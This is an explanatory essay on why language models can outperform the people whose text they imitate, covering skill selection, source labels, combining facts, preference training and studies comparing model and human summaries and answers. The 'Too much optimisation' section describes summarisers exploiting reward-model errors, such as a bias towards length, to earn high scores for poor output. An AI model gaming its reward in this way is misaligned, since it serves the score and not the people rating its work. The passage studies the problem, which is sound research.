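A majority vote fails when most people share a misconception, but on many subjects the people who hold it write little of the text. Lawyers write far more about contracts than about kidney disease, so a model that learns to predict text about contracts learns mostly from people who understand them. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. It can make a model better than all its demonstrators even at a sampling temperature of 1, unlike denoising, in which different people's errors cancel out.

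### When the better informed write more

The proof that exact imitation earns only the average score assumed that every demonstrator was equally likely to answer every question. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption. Let g(a|x) be the probability that a text about question x came from demonstrator a, and let r_a(x) be the reward a can expect on that question. With two demonstrators, a and b, an exact imitator expects g(a|x) · r_a(x) + g(b|x) · r_b(x). It can beat both of them only if

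E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where E is the average over the test questions. The extra chance of seeing a question answered by a has to go with a's extra reward on it.

Since g(a|x) and g(b|x) add up to 1, the model's lead over a on a question is g(b|x) · (r_b(x) − r_a(x)), and its lead over b is g(a|x) · (r_a(x) − r_b(x)). For the model to beat both a and b, both leads must be positive on average, and adding the two averages gives the condition.

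Suppose a lawyer and a physician are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of legal and medical questions, both score 60 percent. Suppose also that each writes 90 percent of the text in their own field and 10 percent in the other's. A model that imitates this text exactly answers a legal question correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, and the probability is the same for a medical question. The model therefore scores 84 percent on the test, 24 points above either person, without lowering the temperature. But it is still six points worse than each expert in their own field.

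A temperature near zero would raise the model's score to 100 percent if the specialists' mistakes in their own fields are random slips, but only to 90 percent if they are settled false beliefs.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the model to beat both demonstrators. The average in it is twice the model's lead over the mean of their scores, so it guarantees only that the model beats that mean. In the example, both people score 60, so a model that beats their mean also beats each of them. Suppose instead that the lawyer is right on 90 percent of legal questions and 60 percent of medical ones, and the physician on 30 and 50 percent. If each still writes 90 percent of the text in their own field, the model scores 67.5 percent, which is above their mean of 57.5 but below the lawyer's 75.

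Selection also fails if specialists write too little. Suppose they write only 10 percent of the text in their field, and laypeople who are right 30 percent of the time write the rest. An exact imitator is right 36 percent of the time, barely more often than the laypeople. A low temperature improves its accuracy if the wrong answers are scattered, but not if the laypeople share one false belief. Cunningham suggests that this may happen with conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience, because the people who talk most about them may be the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts.

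Abreu and colleagues tested selection in their simulated world of fictional facts, which they divided into 5,000 clusters, or subjects. Each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of all the facts, and knew some clusters better than others. An expert who was right about a share s of a cluster wrote down each of its facts with probability α · s + (1 − α), where α measures how closely experts keep to what they know. An expert who is right about 5 percent of a cluster writes down one in twenty of its facts when α = 1, but about one in four when α = 0.8, and gets nearly all of those wrong.

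The researchers trained GPT-2 on a million paragraphs for each setting, with α between 0.8 and 1. With enough experts, the model answered almost every query correctly, even when each expert knew only 1 percent of the facts. Denoising probably helped, since the experts seem to have received their false beliefs separately and the model answered at a temperature of zero. Accuracy also rose consistently with α, which is better evidence for selection. A harder test would give most experts the same false belief about each subject they don't know.

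### How a model can tell its sources apart

A legal question already suggests that a lawyer is writing. In other cases the clues lie in the surrounding text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a simple formula for a model trained on two sources, Wikipedia and the discussion site Reddit:

p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | context, source) · p(source | context), summed over the two sources.

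The model predicts how the text would continue if it came from each source, and weights each prediction by how likely that source is. Suppose Wikipedia's text gives the right answer to some question 95 percent of the time and Reddit's 60 percent. If the context fits both equally well, the model is right 77.5 percent of the time. If the wording makes Wikipedia four times as likely as Reddit, this rises to 88 percent, and if it makes Reddit four times as likely, it falls to 67 percent.

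This helps explain why the wording of a prompt matters. Cunningham quotes a blogger who said that ChatGPT gives a more intelligent answer to a more intelligent question, just as it gives a more Spanish answer to a more Spanish question. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models group authors who share features into "personas" and can use these groups to tell true statements from false ones.

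A model can also learn during training to absorb more from reliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a model on statements about who each alias was. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag and all accurate. The model later answered more questions correctly about people introduced with the reliable tag than about those introduced with the other.

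The effect was small but grew with model size. On a more direct test, which asked for the name behind an alias, statements with a tag new to the model worked even better than those with the reliable tag, a result Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain.

Real documents don't carry reliability tags, but models may use style as a substitute. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, trained Llama 2 on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. When a newspaper-style text and a social-media-style text disagreed, the model gave the newspaper's version the higher probability 60.7 percent of the time. It favoured correctly spelled texts over badly spelled ones 59.5 percent of the time. These tendencies are modest, since 50 percent would mean no preference, but another model favoured newspapers over social media 77.3 percent of the time.

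Li and colleagues then attributed the statements to made-up newspapers and varied how much of the other training text supported each group of newspapers. The model came to favour whichever group agreed with more of the other text. So it learns which sources are usually corroborated, which is a good guide to accuracy only if the other text is mostly right. If most writers share a misconception, the model will favour the sources that repeat it.

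### Steering with labels and outcomes

Developers can label the source of training text so that the model doesn't have to infer it. Castillo and colleagues describe how Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked segments of the training text as good or bad according to a measure of human preferences. Asking the model for good text then reduced undesirable output while preserving its performance on other tasks. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) mentions a related result by Allen-Zhu and Li, in which adding a special token to junk documents helped a model use its limited capacity more efficiently.

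Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used a label that the web supplies for free. They put each page's web domain in front of its text for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the rest, so that the model would also work without it. They then gave the model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, the same test questions with different domains in front:

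| Domain in front of the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The model's stored knowledge was the same in all three rows, so a single line of text made a difference of up to 7.3 points. Better-informed authors may be only part of the reason. A trivia site also looks more like a test than a message board does, so the label may simply have indicated what kind of text would follow. Invented domains also helped. When Gao and colleagues made up suitable ones for ten tasks, such as a quiz site for science questions, the average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 percent. The same domains barely changed the average for a model trained without labels (55.7 to 55.8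 percent), presumably because it hadn't learned to connect domains with the text that follows them.

Labels can help a model make use of very rare experts. In *Representing expertise accelerates learning from pedagogical interaction data* (2026), purely expert demonstrations made up as little as 0.5 percent of the training data. Without labels, models almost never produced the best sequence of actions. In general, they produced it only in proportion to the expert share, as you'd expect of an exact imitator that can't tell who is acting. With labels and a cue for the expert, they produced it about 30 percent of the time, but the labelled models failed completely without the cue. Gao and colleagues saw a milder version of this dependence on labels when they skipped the unlabelled last stage of training. On ARC-Challenge, a model that had always seen domains in training scored 28.8 percent when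 given none, compared with 42.7 percent for ordinary training.

When a prompt has no label, the model has to infer the kind of text from the prompt itself. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) cites earlier work in which labels during training helped only when the later prompt was long enough to show what kind of text it came from.

Developers can also label text by its outcome. For instance, they can mark each chess game with its result and ask the model for moves from games the player won. Suppose players find the good move in some position half the time, and win 60 percent of those games but only 40 percent of the others. Good moves then make up 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 60 percent of the moves played in that position in won games, so a model that imitates the winners exactly plays the good move 60 percent of the time, up from 50. This improvement is small, and labels on individual moves would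 work much better, because a game's result is only weak evidence of how good any single move was.

### Answers that no contributor had

Selection works only when at least one expert knows the answer. Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that none of their simulated experts could answer. In their fictional world, Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and Morrathis Voidstrider heads the government of Galadron Abyss. If one expert knows only the first fact and another knows only the second, neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. A model that has learned both facts might work it out, an ability the researchers call skill generalisation.

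In this experiment, each expert knew one cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 learned from six million paragraphs of single facts, plus 80,000 sentences that joined two facts from the same expert's cluster. It correctly answered 34 percent of the questions that joined facts from different experts. Ignoring the first fact and always giving the most common answer of the right type would score 20 percent. Varying the wording of the single facts raised the model's score to 37 percent.

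When the model could write down the intermediate step, it scored over 60 percent. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns the task back into selection, because some expert knew each step.

They argue that a model would combine facts because doing so is simpler. Memorising 80,000 joined sentences takes 80,000 entries in a lookup table. Storing the roughly 54,500 single facts and looking up two in a row takes 54,500 entries, plus a fixed number for the procedure. A learner biased toward the smaller solution should therefore combine facts if the procedure takes fewer than about 25,500 entries. It would then also answer the questions that cross between experts. Accuracy rose steadily as the researchers added joined sentences, but a model that had fully learned this solution would score far above 34 percent.

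Other evidence suggests that models can combine facts without writing out the steps only under some conditions. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional couples and their birthplaces. The models recalled each fact perfectly, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately with the city where someone's spouse was born. They did well when they could write out the steps. They also succeeded without written steps if the two facts had appeared in the same document, or if one of them was a real fact from their original training. Balesni and colleagues gave their models only 450 worked examples of joined facts, which may partly explain why Abreu and colleagues' much smaller model did better.

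Larger models are better at combining facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. When answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of these two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31 percent and 7 percent.

When a test asks a model to combine real facts, the model may have already read the combined answer somewhere. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Models can also do more than join pairs of facts. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models trained on data that only implied a piece of information could then state it outright without written reasoning.

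A model that correctly answers questions no single contributor can answer meets Cunningham's top grade on those questions. He lists combining what different contributors know as one of the few ways an imitator could reach that grade. His example is GPT-3, which answered questions fairly well in Catalan although Catalan made up about 0.02 percent of its training text. He infers that it could answer some questions in Catalan that no Catalan speaker could.

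This novelty is limited, because somebody already knew each fact and the model had seen many examples of the same kind of combination. A vote among the experts would be useless, since none of them knows the answer, but the two who hold the relevant facts could quickly find it by talking to each other. So the model has beaten every individual, but not necessarily the group. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't capture "skill discovery", and none of these experiments shows a model finding a fact that its sources neither contained nor implied.

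### A specialist's answer against a crowdworker's

Selection is a simple explanation for many of the results in which models outperform crowdworkers. The model may be reproducing what a specialist wrote, in which case it is no more skilled than the people it learned from. Törnberg's party-guessing task fits this explanation well, because news reports often name a senator's party.

What we know about training data is broadly consistent with this. Public training collections come mostly from Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages, and developers filter them before training. Gao and colleagues mainly used a collection of pages that a classifier had picked from a larger collection for their quality, so some of the selection happens before training. A further round of filtering, which kept the top 70 percent, raised the average score only from 55.7 to 56.0 percent. We don't know g(a|x), because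 nobody has published what share of the text on a given subject comes from people who understand it. We therefore can't check Abreu and colleagues' condition for any real chatbot.

The explanation fits less well when researchers write a new codebook. Before Gilardi and colleagues' study, no specialist had labelled its tweets by those rules, so ChatGPT had no such labels to reproduce. At most, it could combine the prompt's instructions with what informed people had written about content moderation, which is closer to generalisation than to selection.

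Some evidence counts against the idea that the models mostly reproduce specialists' judgments. In Bavaresco and colleagues' collection of human judgments, every model's ratings agreed more closely with non-experts' than with experts'. The chatbots' later training on answers and ratings from paid non-experts may explain this. The models' poor results in Bangla don't show whether they rely on specialist writing, because the web has less writing of every kind in Bangla than in English, probably including specialist writing.

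The cleanest test would be to train two models on equal amounts of text, leaving the specialist documents on some subject out of one, and compare both with the same crowdworkers. If the model trained without those documents kept its full lead over the crowdworkers, the specialists' text couldn't have been the source of that lead. An easier test is to look at questions that specialists have long gotten wrong. A model that reproduces what specialists write should repeat their mistakes, so reliably correct answers would cast doubt on the explanation. The explanation would also fail if a model beat specialists in their own field on questions they had already written about. The imitator in the lawyer and physician example never does this through selection alone, because mixing in less-informed writers can only pull its accuracy below the specialist's 90 percent.

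## Preference training and summaries rated above human references

A model trained only to imitate human text learns which answers to favour from how people write. Preference training also uses raters' judgements of which of two outputs is better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used preference training to teach models to summarise Reddit posts, and raters preferred the models' summaries to those the posters had written. Developers have since used much the same method to train chatbots to answer questions.

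### How preference training works

Many Reddit users end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). Stiennon and colleagues kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships. The researchers first trained models to imitate the authors' summaries, so the Reddit authors were the models' demonstrators. They then went through three steps, which developers can repeat:

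1. Raters read a post and two summaries of it, and choose the better one. The summaries come from different versions of the model and from the posts' authors. The published dataset contains about 65,000 such comparisons.
2. The researchers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. This is a copy of the summariser that outputs a single number, a score, instead of text.
3. The summariser writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring summaries more probable.

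Let r(x, y) be the reward model's score for summary y of post x. If a rater preferred y₊ to y₋, the loss on that comparison is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ converts the difference between two summaries' scores into a predicted probability that the rater will choose the first. If the first scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 73 percent. The loss is then 0.31 if the rater chooses it and 1.31 otherwise. Training reduces the average loss by giving higher scores to summaries that raters tend to choose, so raters don't have to judge how good a summary is on an absolute scale.

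In the third step, the summariser doesn't simply maximise this score. It maximises

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the current summariser writes y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the imitation-only model would have written it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a summary that has become 100 times more probable costs 0.23 points. The penalty preserves some variety and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model learned to judge.

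The summariser that maximises R exactly would multiply each summary's original probability by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike lowering the sampling temperature, this favours whatever raters like, even if few demonstrators write it. In the earlier example of a shared false belief, the right answer had a probability of 25 percent. If the reward model gives that answer one point and the others none, preference training with a β of 0.5 would raise its probability to 71 percent.

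### Judging is easier than writing

Preference training can take a model past its demonstrations because people can often recognise a better summary than they would write.

A model that writes no better than its demonstrators can still beat them, without further training, if a judge picks the best of several summaries it writes. Suppose the model produces the same mixture of good and bad summaries as its demonstrators. It writes n summaries of a post, and a perfect judge picks the best. If a demonstrator then writes one new summary, all n + 1 come from the same mixture, so each is equally likely to be the best. The judge's pick therefore beats the demonstrator's summary with probability n / (n + 1), which is 67 percent for two summaries, 80 percent for four and 89 percent for eight.

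The judge can also be imperfect. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, paid them by the hour and answered their questions in a chat room. On one set of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77 percent of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. If a judge picks the better of two summaries with only 73 percent accuracy, the pick still beats a demonstrator's summary 58 percent of the time. A knockout contest among four summaries would raise that win rate to 65 percent.

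Stiennon and colleagues also tried this "best-of-n" method, using the reward model to choose from up to 2,048 summaries per post. When its average score matched the trained summariser's, raters liked the two about equally. But best-of-n can make any given summary at most n times more probable, whereas a typical summary from the larger of the two final summarisers was about a million times more probable than under the imitation-only model. Training can therefore make a model produce summaries that you would be unlikely to find by sampling from it beforehand.

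### The results on Reddit

The imitation-only model with 13 billion parameters won 43 percent of its comparisons with the post writers' own summaries. A preference-trained model a tenth of its size won 61 percent. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70 percent, or about 65 percent after an adjustment for length. This model wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post, so the researchers fitted an equation that predicts raters' choices from each summary's source and length, then set the lengths equal.

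An exact imitator would win half of its comparisons with the people it imitates. The 13-billion-parameter model did worse, even at a temperature of zero, which worked better than higher settings. Averaging out the human writers' mistakes was evidently not enough to make up for the model's own weaknesses, but preference training was.

Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45 percent of the larger preference-trained model's summaries, 23 percent of the human reference summaries and 20 percent of those from an imitation-only model of the same size. The preference-trained models did better on accuracy and coherence, but their biggest gain over imitation was in covering the important information.

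This is one of the few language experiments in which a model beats people who supplied its demonstrations. But each comparison is only with the person who wrote that post, so the result shows that the model usually beats a typical demonstrator and doesn't show whether it beats the best ones. The raters also spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to pay people to spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate, so they don't know how well imitation would have done with better demonstrations.

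The Reddit users who wrote the reference summaries also had different aims from the raters, as Cunningham suspected. They wrote their summaries before the study began, so they couldn't have known the raters' criteria. They were writing for people who could see the title and the full post, whereas the raters judged how well a summary would serve someone who couldn't see the post.

An author may even lose marks for knowing more than the post says. One young man asked for advice about a first date at the beach, and his own summary said he was "terrified". His post said only that he was nervous, excited and a bit scared. He presumably knew how he felt, but under the scoring rules a summary with anything that isn't in the post can get at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. (The preference-trained model called him "a bit nervous", although the post says "really nervous".)

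### Too much optimisation

The reward model only approximates the raters' judgements, and a summariser can exploit its mistakes. To see when this happens, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers against an earlier version of the reward model, with smaller and smaller penalties for drift. As the penalty shrank, raters at first liked the summaries more, then liked them less, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. The most heavily optimised summaries were long, odd and of low quality, though they still conveyed the gist of the post.

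Best-of-n sampling generates n summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n makes it more likely that the chosen summary benefited from an error in the scoring. Suppose one summary in a hundred is bad but has a quirk that gets it the highest possible score. The chosen summary will then be bad about 8 percent of the time when n is 8, 47 percent when n is 64, and 99 percent when n is 512.

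The reward model had at least one such error, a bias towards longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the new version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human raters preferred it about 76 percent of the time. Even a perfect copy of the raters' judgment would include their mistakes, so how much preference training can improve a model depends partly on its raters' skill.

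### References that nobody wrote as summaries

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the Reddit models on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, without training them on news. The reference summaries in this dataset are the bullet-point highlights that the websites print with their articles. Raters scored overall quality from 1 to 7:

| Summary | Average length in characters | Quality |
|---|---|---|
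| Larger preference-trained model (trained on Reddit) | 175 | 5.25 |
| Model of the same size trained to imitate the highlights | 300 | 5.40 |
| The websites' highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the highlights | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The preference-trained model scored below the human references here, though its summaries were little more than half as long. Copying the first three sentences of an article (bottom row) takes no skill, yet it beat the human references easily and kept a small lead (5.68) when the researchers adjusted for length.

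Stiennon and colleagues suspected a mistake, so they checked the 20 articles, out of 143, whose opening sentences raters had scored at least three points above the highlights. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers expected readers to have seen the headline. In 10, they included information that wasn't in the article. The raters were right to mark the highlights down, but a model that beats these highlights hasn't necessarily beaten a person who was trying to summarise the article.

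A second popular dataset, XSum, has worse references. It uses the bolded opening of a BBC article as the summary of the rest. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), MTurk workers judged only 37 percent of XSum's references faithful to their articles, compared with 84 percent of the CNN and *Daily Mail* highlights. This is probably because the dataset removes the opening from the article, so a fact that appears only there looks invented.

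Such references also make poor examples for a model to follow. Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, wrote faithful one-sentence summaries of BBC articles 97 percent of the time when given only an instruction, but 77 percent of the time when given five XSum references as examples.

### The model against freelance writers

To get a fairer human standard, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelancers who had written things like blog posts and product descriptions, and who had done best in a trial round. The freelancers summarised 100 of the news articles in about 50 words each, as if for a newsletter. They earned $4 per summary, for an estimated 12 to 15 minutes' work. MTurk workers rated a sample of the results:

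| Summary | Faithful | Coherence (1–5) | Relevance (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelancers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Most of Instruct Davinci's apparent lead over human writers came from the choice of references. It scored far higher than the original references, but compared with the freelancers' summaries it was slightly ahead on two measures and slightly behind on the third.

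Zhang and colleagues then asked six people to compare 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelancer and one by Instruct Davinci, without telling them which was which. The summaries in each pair were about the same length, because the researchers had learned to ask the model for 25 words to get about 50. Overall, the six people preferred the freelancers' summaries and the model's equally often.

Despite this tie, the readers disagreed about which summaries were better. Some of the six consistently favoured the freelancers and others the model, so agreement on overall preference was barely better than chance (an alpha of 0.07). Even experts may not agree on such comparisons. *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References* (2023) reports an average agreement of only 0.044 among its own researchers when they carefully compared summaries from different models.

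The two kinds of summary were easy to tell apart because the freelancers rephrased and condensed the article, while Instruct Davinci mostly joined pieces copied from it. In a close reading of ten pairs, the freelancers never copied a whole sentence. The passages Instruct Davinci copied averaged 12 words, compared with two for the freelancers. Zhang and colleagues expected the freelancers' style to fit more facts into the same space, but raters found the freelancers' summaries more informative only 51 percent of the time.

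One of the six raters, who had also been one of the freelancers, rephrased heavily when writing but preferred Instruct Davinci's summaries 57 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preference training may benefit from such gaps between how people write and what they like to read. With one person and 100 pairs, though, 57 percent could easily be chance.

### Was summarisation "(almost) dead"?

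Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) went much further in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, concluding that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on single news stories, groups of stories, dialogue, computer code, and English news summarised in Chinese, with 50 texts for each task. All the texts were newer than the models' training data, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs and consistently preferred the models' summaries to the human ones on all five tasks.

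They also counted sentences with "hallucinations", which they divided into statements that contradict the source and statements that add something the source doesn't contain. The table gives their totals, and the number of contradictions that their published percentages imply:

| Task | GPT-4, all | Human, all | GPT-4, contradictions | Human, contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single news stories | 8 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
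| Groups of stories | 5 | 62 | 3 | 17 |
| English to Chinese | 16 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Dialogue | 5 | 15 | 3 | 7 |
| Code | 9 | 46 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 151 | 26 | 44 |

The human summaries had more than three times as many errors as GPT-4's overall, but about 1.7 times as many contradictions. Most of the difference in contradictions comes from summaries of groups of stories. The other human "errors" were additions, some of which may have been true. For example, someone who knows what a program is for may mention a purpose that the code never states.

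Pu and colleagues built their datasets by applying the methods of older ones to new articles from the same news sites, so their references probably had the same weaknesses. For the Chinese summaries, they ran the English references through Google Translate and had a graduate student correct the output. They hired nobody to write good summaries, though they recommend that future references come from experts. Their results show that readers preferred the models' summaries to the kind of reference researchers were using. Instruct Davinci's tie with the freelancers suggests that the models' lead over skilled writers would have been smaller, though GPT-4 was a better model and might have beaten them.

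*Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?* (2024) compared models' summaries of scientific papers with summaries by peer reviewers. The models' summaries scored higher on automatic measures and with human raters, but the paper explicitly avoids calling the models superior. Reviewers write with particular purposes in mind, which can affect both kinds of score.

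### Skilled writers and current models

In the broadest recent comparison, raters preferred the human summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models available in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries were news articles about scientific papers, abstracts of papers that researchers had presented in talks, editors' synopses of Chinese web novels, official summaries of EU laws in 24 languages, and summaries of several news reports on one event. For each of 1,820 documents, three raters ranked the human summary and the five models' summaries without knowing which was which. They ranked the human summary above any given model's between 66 and 90 percent of the time.

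On a smaller set of 120 documents, human summaries led on content, winning 71 percent of comparisons on informativeness and 68 percent on faithfulness, but they won only 42 percent on coherence. When the models had to list the most important claims before writing, the human win rate fell to 66 percent on informativeness and 65 percent on faithfulness. Greater length partly explained the models' lead on Reddit, but it can't explain the human lead here, because the human summaries were shorter than the models'.

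Some of the references may have been in the models' training data, so Liu and colleagues also paid 81 crowdworkers to write 120 new summaries without AI tools. These beat the models on informativeness and faithfulness by slightly more than the published references had. This is surprising because the crowdworkers were not professional writers, and Zhang and colleagues' freelancers had only tied with a much older model. But the crowdworkers had up to two hours per document, while the freelancers typically took about 15 minutes, and the crowdworkers' documents were harder than ordinary news stories.

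The choice of raters may matter as much. Liu and colleagues admitted only the 167 of 787 candidates whose scores on 20 test documents correlated well with an expert's, and later excluded anyone whose scores differed too much from the other raters'. This probably removed careless people, and it helps explain why agreement (alphas of at least 0.70) was so much higher than among Zhang and colleagues' raters. But it would also have removed people who liked the models' smooth style more than the expert did. The result therefore shows what readers who judge like experts prefer, and the general public may feel differently.

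The human lead over the models seems to grow with document length. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three groups by length and had the five models rate the summaries, excluding each model's ratings of its own work. On a five-point scale, the human lead in informativeness grew from 0.18 for the shortest papers to 0.54 for the longest, and the lead in faithfulness grew from 0.26 to 0.57. The models' summaries were slightly more coherent than the human ones for the shortest papers but less coherent for the longest. This may be partly because models are known to overlook material in the middle of long texts.

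The evidence on factual errors is less clear. Liu and colleagues used four automatic checkers that split a summary into claims and look for support for each one. When the checkers could use only the source document, they found support for 80 to 85 percent of the claims in the human summaries and 72 to 80 percent of those in the models' summaries on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, science news, they found support for 69 percent of the claims in the human articles and 72 to 75 percent of those in the models' versions. Journalists often explain a finding with background that isn't in the paper, and the checkers counted this as an error, just as Pu and colleagues' raters counted additions as errors.

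When the checkers could also search the web, the human summaries came out ahead on science news as well. But these articles are on the web, so the checkers may have found the article itself, or others based on it, and counted that as support. The scores also look too low overall. It's hard to believe that about 15 percent of the claims in official EU summaries have no basis in the law they describe, so the checkers probably miss a lot of support that is there.

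Studies that measure how closely a summary's wording matches a human reference also can't show whether models write better summaries than people, because a summary can differ from the reference and still be better. In *Not too long do read* (2025), researchers' very short summaries of the same paper resembled each other more than the models' summaries did on several such measures. But when Stiennon and colleagues compared pairs of summaries from their preference-trained model, scores on ROUGE, a standard measure of shared wording, matched the raters' preferences only about half the time, no better than chance.

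*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) mixed research summaries written by ten specialists with summaries by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Participants picked out the specialist's summary from a set of four in 32 of 50 attempts, compared with about 12 expected by chance. They often mentioned its focus, its completeness and the quality of its references. However, one participant who correctly identified the specialist's summary thought GPT-4o's might be more helpful because it gave dosing ranges.

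## Answers rated above those of volunteers, hired writers and professionals

Many of the human summaries that models beat came from people who were writing quickly or for some other purpose. Human answers to questions can have the same problem, but researchers have tested models against a wider range of people, from anonymous forum users to doctors and paid academic reviewers. The models' lead has mostly persisted even when the human authors were better and had more reason to do well, which suggests that models don't only beat people who haven't tried very hard. But several of the newer studies use a checklist or another model to decide which answer is better, which makes the results harder to interpret.

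### Forum users and paid demonstrators

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a text-only web browser. The model searched, followed links and quoted passages, then wrote a paragraph-length answer that cited them. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The model first learned to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by contractors who used the same browser. Contractors also compared pairs of the model's answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The best version, with 175 billion parameters, wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one the reward model scored highest. Counting a tie as half a win, it won 69 percent of comparisons with the highest-voted Reddit answers and 56 percent of comparisons with the demonstrators' answers.

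The 56 percent matters more, because the demonstrators taught the model the task. They used the same browser as the model, and their instructions stressed much the same qualities as the raters' did. The Reddit users were writing for people who want original, simplified explanations, which the raters weren't looking for, and many questions on that forum get only a few low-effort answers. Nakano and colleagues removed the model's references for the Reddit comparison and hired new raters with minimal instructions, but the model's style still differed from the Reddit users', so raters may have been able to tell the answers apart.

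With imitation alone, the model would probably have written worse answers than its demonstrators. The full system beat an imitation-only version in 68 percent of comparisons. If you convert this win rate and the full system's win rate against the demonstrators into score differences, using the same function σ as in the summarisation experiments, the imitation-only version should beat the demonstrators about 37 percent of the time. Choosing among 64 answers more than made up for this deficit, though the choice was far from perfect. If the model had written as well as the demonstrators and a perfect judge had picked the best of its 64 answers, it would have won more than 98 percent of the time.

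The comparison also gave the model 64 attempts, while the demonstrator had one. Across those attempts, the model could visit many more websites than a person would, and the reward model could then pick the best answer. We don't know how well the demonstrators would have done if they had drafted several answers and submitted their favourite. As with the Reddit summaries, the model was compared with a typical demonstrator rather than the best one.

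The model's answers were about as factually accurate as the demonstrators', so its small overall lead presumably came from other qualities, such as coherence. Raters found it hard to spot subtle fabrications. References help, because checking whether a source supports a claim is easier than researching the claim from scratch, but raters then also reward a model for quoting whatever they find convincing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, the model gave answers that were both true and informative 54 percent of the time, less often than people did. Asked whether a wish made in a dream would succeed, it answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

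### Writers hired for the job

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared two of Anthropic's early models with freelance writers. They hired writers with successful past work and good reviews through the platform Upwork, and asked them to write nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The models then replied to the same prompts. Crowdworkers preferred the replies of the model trained to be both helpful and harmless over the writers' replies 56 percent of the time, and those of the model trained only to be helpful 51 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues describe the models and the writers as roughly comparable.

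The researchers generated 17 replies to each prompt and used the one their preference model ranked in the middle, so this result doesn't depend on picking the best of many attempts. However, the models had an advantage over the writers because they had learned from the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who also rated the replies. The writers came from outside this group and had only a few examples of what was wanted.

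Some of the writers also made little effort. One prompt asked for everything the assistant knew about fracking, including whether the rumours about it were true. The writer admitted to not knowing exactly how fracking works, then listed some harms in two sentences. The model explained the technique and outlined the arguments on both sides. A competent writer could have done the same with a few minutes' reading, so this example shows little about the limits of human skill.

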